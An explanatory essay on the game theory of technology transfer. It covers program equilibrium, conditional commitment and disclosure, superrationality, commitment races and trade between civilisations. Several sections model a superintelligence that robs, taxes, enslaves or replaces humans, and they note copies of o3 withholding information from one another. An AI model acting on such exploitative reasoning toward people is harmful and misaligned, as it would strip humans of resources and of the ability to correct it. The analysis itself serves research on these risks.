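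The market that Rahaman and colleagues designed partly avoids this, because sellers send their offers to the buyer's agent, which forgets the ones it rejects, so the buyer never learns that they existed. But the buyer has to post its question first, which can reveal its plans. Schlegel and Sun point out a similar problem in takeovers, where news that a large company is interested in a smaller one can raise the smaller company's price.

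## Agents that can read or predict each other

Two firms that will deal with each other only once can't deter cheating by threatening to end their trade. With von Hippel's steel mill payoffs, each firm earns 20 if both share and 14 if both withhold, while a firm that shares alone earns 10 and its partner 24. If no court will enforce a swap, both withhold, because each firm earns 4 more by withholding, whatever the other does.

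This reasoning assumes that one firm's decision has no bearing on the other's. That assumption fails if each firm acts through a computer program that the other firm's program can read. It may also fail if the two firms can't inspect each other but reason in the same way, although philosophers disagree about whether that gives either of them a reason to share.

### Programs that look for a copy of themselves

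*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses games in which the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's text and then picks an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma shares if the other program is identical to itself and withholds otherwise. If both firms submit it, each earns 20. A firm that submits anything else can earn at most 14, because the other firm's program withholds. The swap succeeds without a court or later dealings, but each firm must know that the program it reads is the one that will run and hand over the know-how. Sealed hardware that certifies its own software could provide this assurance.

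The equilibrium is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one programmer adds even a comment, the other program will withhold the technology. Firms can avoid this by agreeing on a text in advance, but programs written by strangers years apart will almost never match.

A program that cooperates when it finds a password in its opponent's code is easier to exploit than one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

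### Programs that prove what the other will do

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot shares if it can prove that the other program will share with it, and otherwise withholds. The other program's wording no longer matters. If FairBot's rules of proof are sound, it never shares with a program that withholds from it.

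It looks as if two FairBots would go round in circles, because each must prove what the other will do before it acts. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they don't. Take any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. The argument for two FairBots then runs as follows:

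1. Suppose a proof exists that both FairBots share.
2. Each FairBot can then prove that the other shares, so by its own rule it shares.
3. So if "both share" is provable, it is true. The system can prove this, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both share.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof and shares.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose each program withheld if it could prove that the other withholds, and shared otherwise. The same five steps would then prove that both withhold.

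A real program also can't search for proofs for ever. The mathematician Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots still share if each checks only proofs up to some length, as long as the limits are high enough. The two limits can differ. The greater difficulty arises when the program is a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about such a network's output.

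### Programs that run each other

A program can instead run the other one to see what it does. If both programs always do this, each run starts another and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that shares outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, each run may start another, but eventually one run shares without starting another. Each earlier run then copies the choice of the run it started, so both programs share. With ε = 5 per cent, a chain lasts 20 runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In effect, the two programs simulate a series of exchanges before they make the real one.

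Because of the random element, a program that withholds its technology sometimes receives the other's anyway. A program that always withholds earns 24 with probability ε and 14 otherwise, for an average of 14 + 10ε, or 14.5 when ε is 5 per cent. The average stays below 20 as long as ε is less than 0.6, so a firm with these payoffs has no reason to cheat.

Barasz and colleagues also designed a less generous program, PrudentBot. It shares only if it can prove both that the other program will share with it and that the other program would withhold from a program that always withholds. The table shows what a firm earns with each program against three kinds of partner and against a copy of the same program.

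| Firm's program | Partner always shares | Partner always withholds | Partner uses FairBot | Partner uses the same program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share only with an identical program | 24 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| FairBot | 20 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| PrudentBot | 24 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulation, ε = 5% | 20 | 13.8 | 20 | 20 |

A firm that shares unconditionally does as well as any other when it meets FairBot, but PrudentBot takes the firm's know-how and gives nothing back. So when agents can read each other, sharing unconditionally carries an extra risk, because partners can see that they will receive the know-how whatever they do.

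Firms can share technology without agreeing on one method in advance. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and the simulating program share with each other. PrudentBot also shares with them after a small change that lets it tolerate the simulating program's randomness. None of these programs can share with a program that shares only with exact copies of itself.

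Simulation is harder with more than two programs. In a group of three, a program that simulates both of its partners starts 1.9 new runs on average when ε is 5 per cent, and each of those starts 1.9 more, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that the runs stop together. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's method allows.

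### What conditional commitments allow

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes an agent's action depend on another agent's rule or action. A program is one kind, and a shop's advertised promise to match any competitor's price is another. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, worked out what such commitments can achieve in general.

Their main result covers any two-player game with finitely many actions and payoffs that both players know. Each player can either bind itself to a rule that responds to the other player's rule, or decline to commit and simply play the game. For each feasible outcome that gives both players at least as much as they could secure if the other did its worst, there is a pair of rules that supports it. In the know-how game, the worst a partner can do is withhold, so that minimum is 14.

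It matters that each rule responds to the other rule rather than to the resulting action, because rules that respond to each other's actions can be impossible to satisfy together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to charge $50 less than any competitor. No pair of prices could satisfy both promises.

In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the players add their numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to pick an outcome with the probabilities in the plan. Neither player can bias the draw, because the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action, which holds the other to its minimum, so neither gains by submitting a different plan.

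The theorem allows very unequal deals. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the know-how payoffs, the firm that shares less earns 21.6 on average and its partner earns 16. The partner accepts this because the other firm's program will withhold if the partner submits any other program, which would leave the partner with 14. The favoured firm could share as little as 40 per cent of the time, which would give it 22.4 and its partner 14. Below that, the partner would do better to withhold.

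Mutual withholding is also an equilibrium. The threat of withholding keeps both firms to whatever plan they agree on, so the theorem doesn't help them choose one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, so they need to talk first.

### Revealing secrets on condition

Kalai and colleagues assume that both players know the payoffs, but agents that trade technology often don't. Suppose a seller needs at least 5 for a process, and a buyer's gain from it is equally likely to be 10 or 6. If the seller has to name a single price, it does best to ask for 10, which gains it 2.5 on average, compared with 1 at a price of 6. But a buyer that would gain only 6 refuses to pay 10, so a worthwhile sale fails half the time.

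Conditional commitments help only partly when players have private information. Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extended the result of Kalai and colleagues to this case, but added a requirement, called incentive compatibility, that no player gain by pretending to be a different type. A rule that charges the keener buyer 8 and the other 5.50 fails this requirement, because the keener buyer would pose as the other.

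DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove the requirement by letting agents also commit to reveal information on condition. Their argument makes these assumptions:

- The agents can bind themselves to rules that respond to one another's rules.
- They can prove what they reveal, so a false disclosure is impossible.
- They start with the same probabilities for each other's secrets.
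- They can all see the same random signal.

Each agent reveals its secret only to agents whose rules commit them to do the same and to act as agreed. The agents punish any agent with a different rule and tell it nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibria then include every feasible outcome that each agent, knowing only its own secret, prefers to being punished. These include all the efficient outcomes. In the example, the buyer has to prove its true gain before the seller will sell at either price, so it can no longer pose as the other type.

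The condition matters because proof can also reveal information that the other side could exploit. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, one country offers another a share of disputed territory. The second country could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weak, and the first country would then attack there. A strong country therefore keeps inspectors out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it makes a poor offer and the two go to war. Conditional disclosure avoids this because the second country admits inspectors only if the first has already bound itself not to attack. A buyer of technology faces a similar problem if the only way to prove how little a process is worth to it is to show the seller its own research.

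DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a simulating program that approximately carries out such a rule. If the highest possible payoff is 24 and ε is 1 per cent, cheating can gain at most about 0.5. The design depends on programs not knowing whether they are in a simulation, because a program that knew might share in the simulation and withhold in reality.

A technology holder faces another difficulty because its code may contain the know-how it wants to trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision rule separate from the secrets. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. In 2023, they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, to meet the assumptions.

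Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues argue in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) that revealing source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible commitments. They propose instead that each agent suggest an action, see the other agents' proposals and then decide whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and AI agents trained this way outperformed those trained by several other methods. But the environment enforces the commitments, so the method would help our two firms only if they had some substitute for a court.

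### Agents that reason alike

Now suppose the firms can't read or verify anything about each other, but each believes that the other thinks as it does. Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument for cooperating here. Two fully rational players in the same position will make the same choice, just as two good students given the same arithmetic problem will get the same answer. Both players will therefore get 20 if they cooperate or 14 if they don't, so each should cooperate.

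Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this superrationality and argued that knowing that the other player thinks similarly is enough to justify it. He tested the idea in a 1983 column for *Scientific American* by asking 20 acquaintances to play a prisoner's dilemma with one another by post, and 14 of them defected.

The argument doesn't need perfect similarity. An evidential decision theorist treats its own choice as evidence about what else is true, including what the other agent will do. Let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. With R as the shared-use value and ΔR as the exclusivity value, the expected payoffs are

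sharing: q × 2R + (1 − q) × R = R(1 + q)

withholding: q(R + ΔR) + (1 − q)(2R + ΔR) = 2R + ΔR − qR

Sharing is better when q exceeds (1 + ΔR/R)/2. With R = 10 and ΔR = 4, the threshold is 0.7. At q = 0.8, the expected payoff is 18 for sharing and 16 for withholding.

This formula assumes that a match is equally likely whichever choice the giver makes. More generally, the giver has an evidential reason to share only if the probability that the other agent shares is higher by more than ΔR/R, or 40 percentage points here, when the giver shares than when it withholds. If that probability is 90 per cent either way, the giver has no such reason. ΔR/R is also the smallest discount factor at which the two firms could keep trading in repeated dealings.

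For people, q is hard to estimate. Oesterheld remarks that it is unclear how similar even two brothers are, whereas copies of one AI model are common. But copies can just as easily make the same wrong choice. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, copies of o3 with the same weights and instructions withheld information from one another. Copies may also stop making the same choices once they are in different positions, for example if one holds a valuable technology and the other holds very little.

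*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends the argument to agents that can never interact. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that reason alike but have different goals. When one of them decides to help with the others' goals, it gains evidence that the others are deciding to help with its own. Oesterheld concludes that such agents should all pursue a compromise between their goals, with each doing what is easy from its own position. An agent would have to guess what the others want and how closely their decisions correlate with its own, because it could never check.

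### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because they think an agent should consider only what its choice causes. The other firm's decision doesn't depend causally on this firm's, so this firm should treat it as fixed. Withholding then yields 24 instead of 20 if the other firm shares, and 14 instead of 10 if it doesn't. A high q is good news about the partner, but sharing to get that news leaves this firm 4 worse off.

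The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, to which Barasz and colleagues compare their game. A player can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000. Evidential decision theorists leave the $1,000 and usually find the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the box.

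Evidential decision theorists reply that pairs of evidential reasoners end up with 20, while pairs of causal reasoners end up with 14. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say it shows only that being known as someone who shares is useful. Neither side has an argument the other must accept, so an agent that considers relying on superrationality also has to ask which theory its partner follows, because a partner that follows causal decision theory will withhold.

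Program equilibrium avoids the dispute. A firm that submits FairBot causes the other program to find a proof that FairBot will share, and therefore to share as well, so causal decision theory also recommends submitting it. An agent that can show its reasoning to a partner therefore has a much firmer basis for a one-off exchange than one that only hopes the partner reasons the same way.

### Whether such a gift is unconditional

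A superrational giver asks for nothing in return, so its gift is by definition an unconditional transfer. But it gives only if it believes the recipient is making the same choice.

One way to classify the gift is by what the giver would do if it learned the recipient's decision first. A firm using FairBot shares once it has proved that its partner shares, and withholds if it finds no proof, so its transfer is conditional. An evidential decision theorist withholds if it learns that its partner has withheld, since 14 is more than 10, but it also withholds if it learns that its partner has shared, since 24 is more than 20. In both cases, its own choice gives it no new evidence about its partner's. The superrational gift therefore makes sense only while the giver doesn't know the recipient's decision, and it can't be conditional on the recipient's behaviour.

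So the transfer is formally unconditional, although the giver's motive resembles a trader's. Such a giver therefore has reason to decide before it learns what its partner did, or to commit to a policy in advance.

### Merging goals instead of trading

Agents that can read and rewrite their own programs might go further than a swap and merge their values. The forum LessWrong describes a "values handshake", an idea from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both predict that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves into a single successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix, instead of fighting or dividing the universe.

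They avoid the losses a war would cause. The successor can also use each resource for whichever product it suits best without trading, and it deals with third parties as a single agent.

What the successor makes depends heavily on how it combines the two goals. Suppose any unit of matter can become one paperclip or one thumbtack. A successor that counts a paperclip as 0.6 and a thumbtack as 0.4, and maximises the sum, will make only paperclips. To get the mix it agreed to, the thumbtack AI should insist on a goal such as P^0.6 × T^0.4, where P and T are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks. A successor with that goal devotes 60 per cent of the matter to paperclips.

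After a merger, the giver and recipient are one agent, so transfers require no compensation. The merged agent counts both sides' gains and losses as its own, so it passes know-how from one part of itself to another whenever the total gain is worth more than the resources used to copy it.

Before the merger, however, the two AIs have a strong reason to withhold technology. If the stronger one gives away a weapon design that evens the odds, its share of the mix drops from 60 to 50 per cent. If it waits until the merger is binding, it loses almost nothing by giving the design away. They first have to exchange evidence of their strength and goals, and proof that neither has hidden a copy of its old self. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve these problems. Alexander's proposal assumes they are already solved, since it applies to superintelligences that trust each other.

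### Racing to commit

When there are many possible equilibria, an agent that commits first can choose the terms, so both agents may commit at the same time to incompatible demands. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in 2019.

Suppose each firm can submit one of two programs. The flexible program prefers an equal swap but accepts any deal that earns its firm more than 14. The demanding program shares half the time if its partner always shares, and otherwise never shares. The table shows what a firm earns.

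| | Partner is flexible | Partner is demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is flexible | 20 | 15 |
| Firm is demanding | 22 | 14 |

A firm does best by demanding when its partner is flexible, and by being flexible when its partner demands. If neither firm can see the other's choice and both follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to demand two thirds of the time. They then clash in 44 per cent of cases and earn an average of 16.7, compared with 20 for two flexible programs. A clash here means only a missed swap, but it could do far more harm between armed states or AI systems that threaten each other with worse.

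If one firm visibly commits first, the other does best to give in and take 15, so both have reason to hurry. Kokotajlo worried that this could push agents to commit before they have thought much about each other. An agent that studies its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, and then the sensible response is to concede, whereas it might have held out if it had never looked. The technology that makes conditional commitments credible could make this problem worse, because it also makes rash commitments credible.

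Talking first helps if both sides are willing to wait. A lottery can help when they can't agree who should get the better terms. Kalai and colleagues describe a method in which each player secretly writes down 1 or 2. A contract then gives one player the better outcome if the numbers match and the other player the better outcome if they don't. Either player can guarantee itself an even chance by choosing at random.

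A firm can also make demands unprofitable without refusing them all. Suppose its program gives in to a demanding partner only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise withholds. The partner then expects 19.6 from demanding, less than the 20 it would get from an equal swap. The firm still averages 14.7 against a partner that demands anyway, more than the 14 it would get by always refusing. Two firms with slightly different ideas of a fair split would also reach a deal most of the time. But the method deters only a partner that reads the program before it commits, and it leaves open how harshly to treat small departures from an equal swap, which Oesterheld says game theory has not settled.

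## Giving technology to much weaker agents

Most reasons to share technology depend on the recipient having something the giver wants, such as cheaper goods, know-how or money. A much weaker agent may seem to have nothing to offer, and a stronger agent could perhaps take whatever it has. People who expect humans to be in this position with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, often say it wouldn't trade with humans because "we don't trade with ants".

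### Why people don't trade with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this explanation is wrong even about ants, because they could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing insects off crops, carrying glue into cracks or checking for smoke inside walls. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that $5 worth of sugar would be enough to hire it. It could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People can't get this work by force, since killing the ants would yield only their dirt and a few crumbs.

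Grace thinks the real obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise from five minutes earlier. Even very simple communication would help both sides. For example, people could offer a colony a plate of honey to leave the house. AI systems can talk to humans, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

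But Grace also points out that ants can do many things that people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Grace doesn't think this will necessarily happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. That offer is worth at most the effort of removing the creature by force, which may be very little for a superintelligence.

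### What communication doesn't solve

People can communicate with horses and dogs well enough to get work from them, but they mostly own these animals and breed them to be obedient. Better communication can therefore lead to control instead of trade. Killing weaker agents may also take fewer resources than controlling or trading with them. In a discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant argued that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if they could trade with mosquitoes.

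For trade to make sense, the stronger agent must also have no better way to get the same work done. Comparative advantage can meet this condition even if the weaker agent is worse at everything, but the theory assumes that both sides keep their workers and land. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 20 to it. The AI gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains even more by taking the land and energy.

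Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that weaker agents can earn a living, even if nobody steals from them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace humans in every job. Adding more of this AI has the same effect on wages as adding more workers. In a competitive market, a wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which falls when the number of workers grows faster than the other inputs to production.

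Suppose output is proportional to labour^0.5 × capital^0.3 × land^0.2. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same, wages fall by about three quarters. Technology would have to become four times as productive to prevent this. Barnett thinks technology may improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but that physical limits will eventually slow its improvement. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

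Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they will within a century. People could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity, unlike horses, which had no such income. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter pointed out that there are fewer horses now than in the past, and that we can use comparative advantage to work out who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid.

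### When humans can punish a thief or leave

An AI that wants what humans produce may have reasons not to take all of it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson considers four cases, with humans in a weaker position each time.

In the first case, a human government can still punish theft. Suppose the AI gains 4 by buying the zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if humans take the zinc back and punish it. It will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. Humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. If they lose 3 by punishing, they will punish a theft that loses them 8 but tolerate one that loses them 2. This case fits a moderately powerful AI, since a much stronger one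 could evade any punishment.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, and humans can move. If the AI steals everything, it gets 10 now and only 2 in every later round, because humans take some of their production elsewhere. If it skims off part of what they make, it gets 6 every round and they stay. With a discount factor of δ, skimming is at least as good as stealing if

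6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5

This result depends on humans having somewhere better to go. They can take their skills with them, but not a mine. Thompson assumes the neighbouring AI takes less than the local one would, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If the AIs agree on how much to take, moving doesn't help.

### When one AI controls everything

Thompson's third case is a single AI that humans can't escape. The AI still has a reason for restraint, which Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who expects to take a share of a society's output for a long time has an "encompassing interest" in it, meaning the ruler gains when the society produces more. If the AI takes everything, humans have little reason to produce more zinc, so with the same payoffs as before, the AI will tax them instead of robbing them if δ is at least 0.5.

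Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient because it has no natural lifespan. That seems plausible, although an AI that might lose power would be less patient. A 10 per cent chance of being overthrown each round would cut a discount factor of 0.95 to about 0.86, which is still well above the threshold.

The AI's patience protects humans only if they are the best available source of zinc. Thompson's model assumes that the AI's income after a theft is lower than its income from taxes. Suppose the AI can also seize everything for 10, spend 20 on machines, and earn 8 from the same mines in every later round. The table shows what each plan is worth to the AI now.

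| Discount factor | Tax humans | Rob them once and take what is left | Replace them with machines | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | −6.6 | rob |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14.7 | 8.7 | tax |
| 0.95 | 120 | 48 | 142 | replace |

An impatient AI robs humans and a moderately patient one taxes them. But once δ is above about 0.89, the AI does best by paying for the machines and doing without humans. So the patience that Thompson relies on can make the outcome worse.

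Thompson argues that humans would stay useful because of comparative advantage. For example, an AI may prefer to use its computing power on interstellar engineering and leave zinc production to people. This argument is reasonable while computing power is scarce and humans need few resources. It fails if the AI would gain more by using the land and energy that humans use for something else.

Even if the argument works, humans might not have good lives, since Thompson includes slavery in this case. An AI that owned humans would have reason to feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them if this increased what it could take from them.

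### Paying for goods that don't exist yet

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from humans, so it has no interest in their later output. If they have already produced a lot of zinc, it will steal all of it. Humans who foresee this produce only enough for themselves. If the AI wants more, it then has to pay in advance because there is no surplus to steal. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

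Suppose the AI gains 4 from buying the zinc, 3 from ignoring humans and doing something else, and 1 from robbing people who have almost nothing. It has to wait for delivery, so the purchase is worth 4β now, where β is the AI's discount factor over that time. It therefore pays in advance if β is at least 3/4. Humans deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

Thompson says humans are worse off here than under the patient monopolist. But in the model, they get the full benefit of trade if the AI is patient enough to pay, whereas the monopolist gives them nothing for what it takes.

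The weak point is that the AI might force people to produce zinc by threatening to hurt them, or take back its payment once it has the zinc. It can't take back know-how or food that people have already eaten, so technology is a good form of advance payment. But if the AI could gain 5 by making its own zinc, it wouldn't buy from humans, however patient it was.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if the AI is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor escape from it. This usefully corrects the idea that a strong agent with different goals will always take everything at once. But the conclusion holds only while humans are worth keeping as producers.

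### Technology as an investment

Thompson's model doesn't include technology transfer, but it implies a reason for it. An agent that takes a lasting share of another's output gains by raising that output.

Suppose humans produce 12 units a round and the AI takes half. A better smelting process would raise their output to 16, so the AI's share would rise from 6 to 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 2 in every later round is worth 18 now. If teaching humans the process uses 5 units, the AI gains 13 by giving it away. It doesn't need to ask for anything in return, because it will collect its share anyway. A company that owns a fifth of a small supplier has the same kind of reason to teach it a better process for free.

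The recipient also needs a reason to use the technology. If the new process takes extra effort that humans value at 2.5 a round, they won't use it, because the AI would leave them only 2 of the 4 in extra output. If the AI promises to take only a quarter of the extra output, humans keep 3 and adopt the process. The AI then gets an extra 1 a round, which has a present value of 9 and still covers the cost of 5. Thompson similarly argues that a ruler may gain by binding itself to a fixed limit on taxes so that its subjects produce more.

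An AI that taxes weaker agents would share ways to produce more of what it can tax, but not weapons or anything that made it easier for people to escape or to hide what they produce. When several AIs compete, a gift may attract people from neighbouring areas, but they can also leave with what they have learned.

Giving humans technology could even make an AI prefer keeping them to replacing them. In the example with the machines, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers replacing humans, which is worth 142, to taxing them, which is worth 120. If the AI spends 5 on teaching humans a process that raises its tax income from 6 to 8 from the next round, taxing them becomes worth 153. But the AI could often use the same process in its own machines, which would make replacement the better option again.

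### Expecting to meet a stronger agent

A powerful agent may also have reason to help weaker ones because it may itself meet a stronger one. Suppose every agent follows the rule "treat a weaker agent as it treated those weaker than itself". An agent that helps weaker agents can then expect help from stronger ones. If an agent loses 2 units of value by helping and gains 10 by being helped, helping is worthwhile on average when the chance that it brings help later is above 20 per cent (ignoring the delay).

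This simple rule has a flaw, however. Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D, each stronger than the one before, and B refuses to help A. The rule allows C to punish B by refusing to help it. But D will help C only if C has helped B, so if C thinks it is likely enough to meet D, it does better to help B. In that case B goes unpunished, so the threat of punishment gives it no reason to help A.

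The agents can fix this by treating refusal to help a cheat as good conduct. C can then punish B without losing D's help. But D must then know how B treated A as well as how C treated B, and agents further along the chain may need to know even more. This information may be hard to get, especially if the victims no longer exist.

Even the improved rule doesn't give an agent a reason to be the first to follow it. If nobody else rewards help, an agent that helps only lowers its own payoff by 2, so universal selfishness is also an equilibrium. Cooperation also requires that the chain have no known end. An agent that is sure it is the strongest has no reason to help, and if the others know which agent this is, the next strongest has no reason to help either, and so on down the chain. An AI with technology close to the limits of physics might think it unlikely that anything stronger exists.

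Restraint could still require so little sacrifice that a small chance of a reward from a stronger agent would justify it. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. But the AI would still need a reason to do so, since if it gains nothing from sparing Earth, it ends up with slightly more by taking that light too. An agent that acts on such small chances also has to consider the chance that a stronger agent would reward ruthlessness.

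The argument therefore requires enforcement or correlated choice. If there are good records, the stronger agents do the enforcing. Otherwise, the agent has only the evidential reasoning behind superrational gifts, which causal decision theorists reject. Either way, the argument more easily supports leaving weaker agents alone than giving them technology, which takes more resources and may be risky.

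### Giving without expecting a return

A benevolent agent gives technology because it cares what happens to the recipient. It needs no taxes, witnesses or stronger agents to motivate it, and it can be generous even if it cares only a little. Suppose handing over a medical process takes 1 unit of the giver's resources, benefits the recipient by 1,000 units and doesn't otherwise affect the giver. If the giver values the recipient's benefit at just 0.2 per cent of an equal benefit to itself, the gift is worth 2 units to it, more than the 1 it gives up. Weak agents often have so little that even old technology is worth a great deal to them.

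Even a benevolent giver may withhold a technology that the recipient would hurt itself with, or make the transfer conditional on training.

The recipient may find it hard to tell why it is getting help, because an investor and a benevolent agent may give it the same process. Once the recipient has nothing left to tax, the investor stops giving, while the benevolent agent continues. An agent worried about its reputation continues only as long as it expects someone stronger to find out how it treats the recipient. By the time humans could observe this difference in a superintelligence, they might no longer be able to do anything about it.

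## Exchange between civilisations light years apart

An AI on Earth could tax or rob humans, but a civilisation 50 light years away would need at least 50 years to deliver a threat. Distance protects weak agents from strong ones. It also slows trade, and no court could enforce a contract between civilisations at different stars.

Nobody has detected another civilisation, so arguments about whether others exist, what they want and how they would trade rely on physics, comparisons with life on Earth, and game theory.

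### Why they would trade information

Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 125 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, that costs $12.5 million, not counting the fuel the ship has to carry or the energy it needs to slow down. The trip to a star 12 light years away would then take 120 years. Sandberg concludes in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* that shipping would use up the gains from trading raw resources, so any trade would more likely involve information or services.

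A radio signal travels ten times as fast as a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light, and the sender keeps the original. In Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake calculated that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico could send one bit per second to an identical telescope anywhere in the galaxy. That is about four megabytes a year, enough for several long books. A signal with a wider range of frequencies carries more information but fades into the noise over a shorter distance.

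A signal can't carry the engineers who know how to make a design work, and the recipient may not understand the signal at all. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a shared context, so people can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers but not by exchanging signals across light years. If so, civilisations can't trade technology by radio alone. Diagrams and mathematics might solve part of this problem, but nobody can test that without a second civilisation.

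A probe might work better than signals sent between stars. The physicist and novelist David Brin points out that a probe could wait near a planet with life for millions of years until an intelligent species evolves. It could then answer questions within seconds and teach its language through conversation.

### Free encyclopedias and fair trades

Some early writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) hoped to receive a library of everything an older civilisation knew. Sagan called it the Encyclopedia Galactica, as the artist Jon Lomberg recalls in an article for the SETI League. Sagan and Drake thought one-way messages might already be travelling to Earth, because only very long-lived and patient civilisations could hold a dialogue.

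Such a broadcast would be an unconditional transfer to everyone. The giver can't expect cheaper imports from a planet it doesn't trade with, so its motive would have to be altruism, the hope of a reply, or a wish to be remembered. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, suggested that a civilisation facing its end might broadcast its knowledge to preserve its culture. Such a civilisation would have no later trades to spoil by giving everything away.

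Brin doubts that altruism is common enough to count on. In nature, animals make most of their sacrifices for relatives, and they are less generous to more distant kin. People who rush to a beach to save stranded whales are an exception, but their ancestors would have eaten the whales, and Brin thinks people became kinder partly because they no longer needed the meat. Exchanging favours is much more widespread among animals, so Brin expects aliens to understand a fair trade even if they don't understand altruism.

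Humans may have little to offer an older civilisation except their art, music and books. Brin worries that people would enthusiastically transmit all of it within days of first contact, and then have nothing left to exchange for the knowledge they want. In a discussion on Centauri Dreams, the writer Keith Cooper uses Brin's argument against the Encyclopedia Galactica, which Cooper calls a fantasy. A civilisation that broadcasts all its knowledge would also have nothing left to trade.

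Suppose humans send a tenth of their library and offer the rest in exchange for know-how. An altruist would send its know-how anyway. A trader would send it to get the other nine tenths, but would have no reason to if it already had the whole library. Holding something back therefore brings in at least as much know-how from either type as sending everything would, although the trader's takes an extra round trip to arrive. The sample also shows the trader what it would be getting, which partly solves the disclosure problem.

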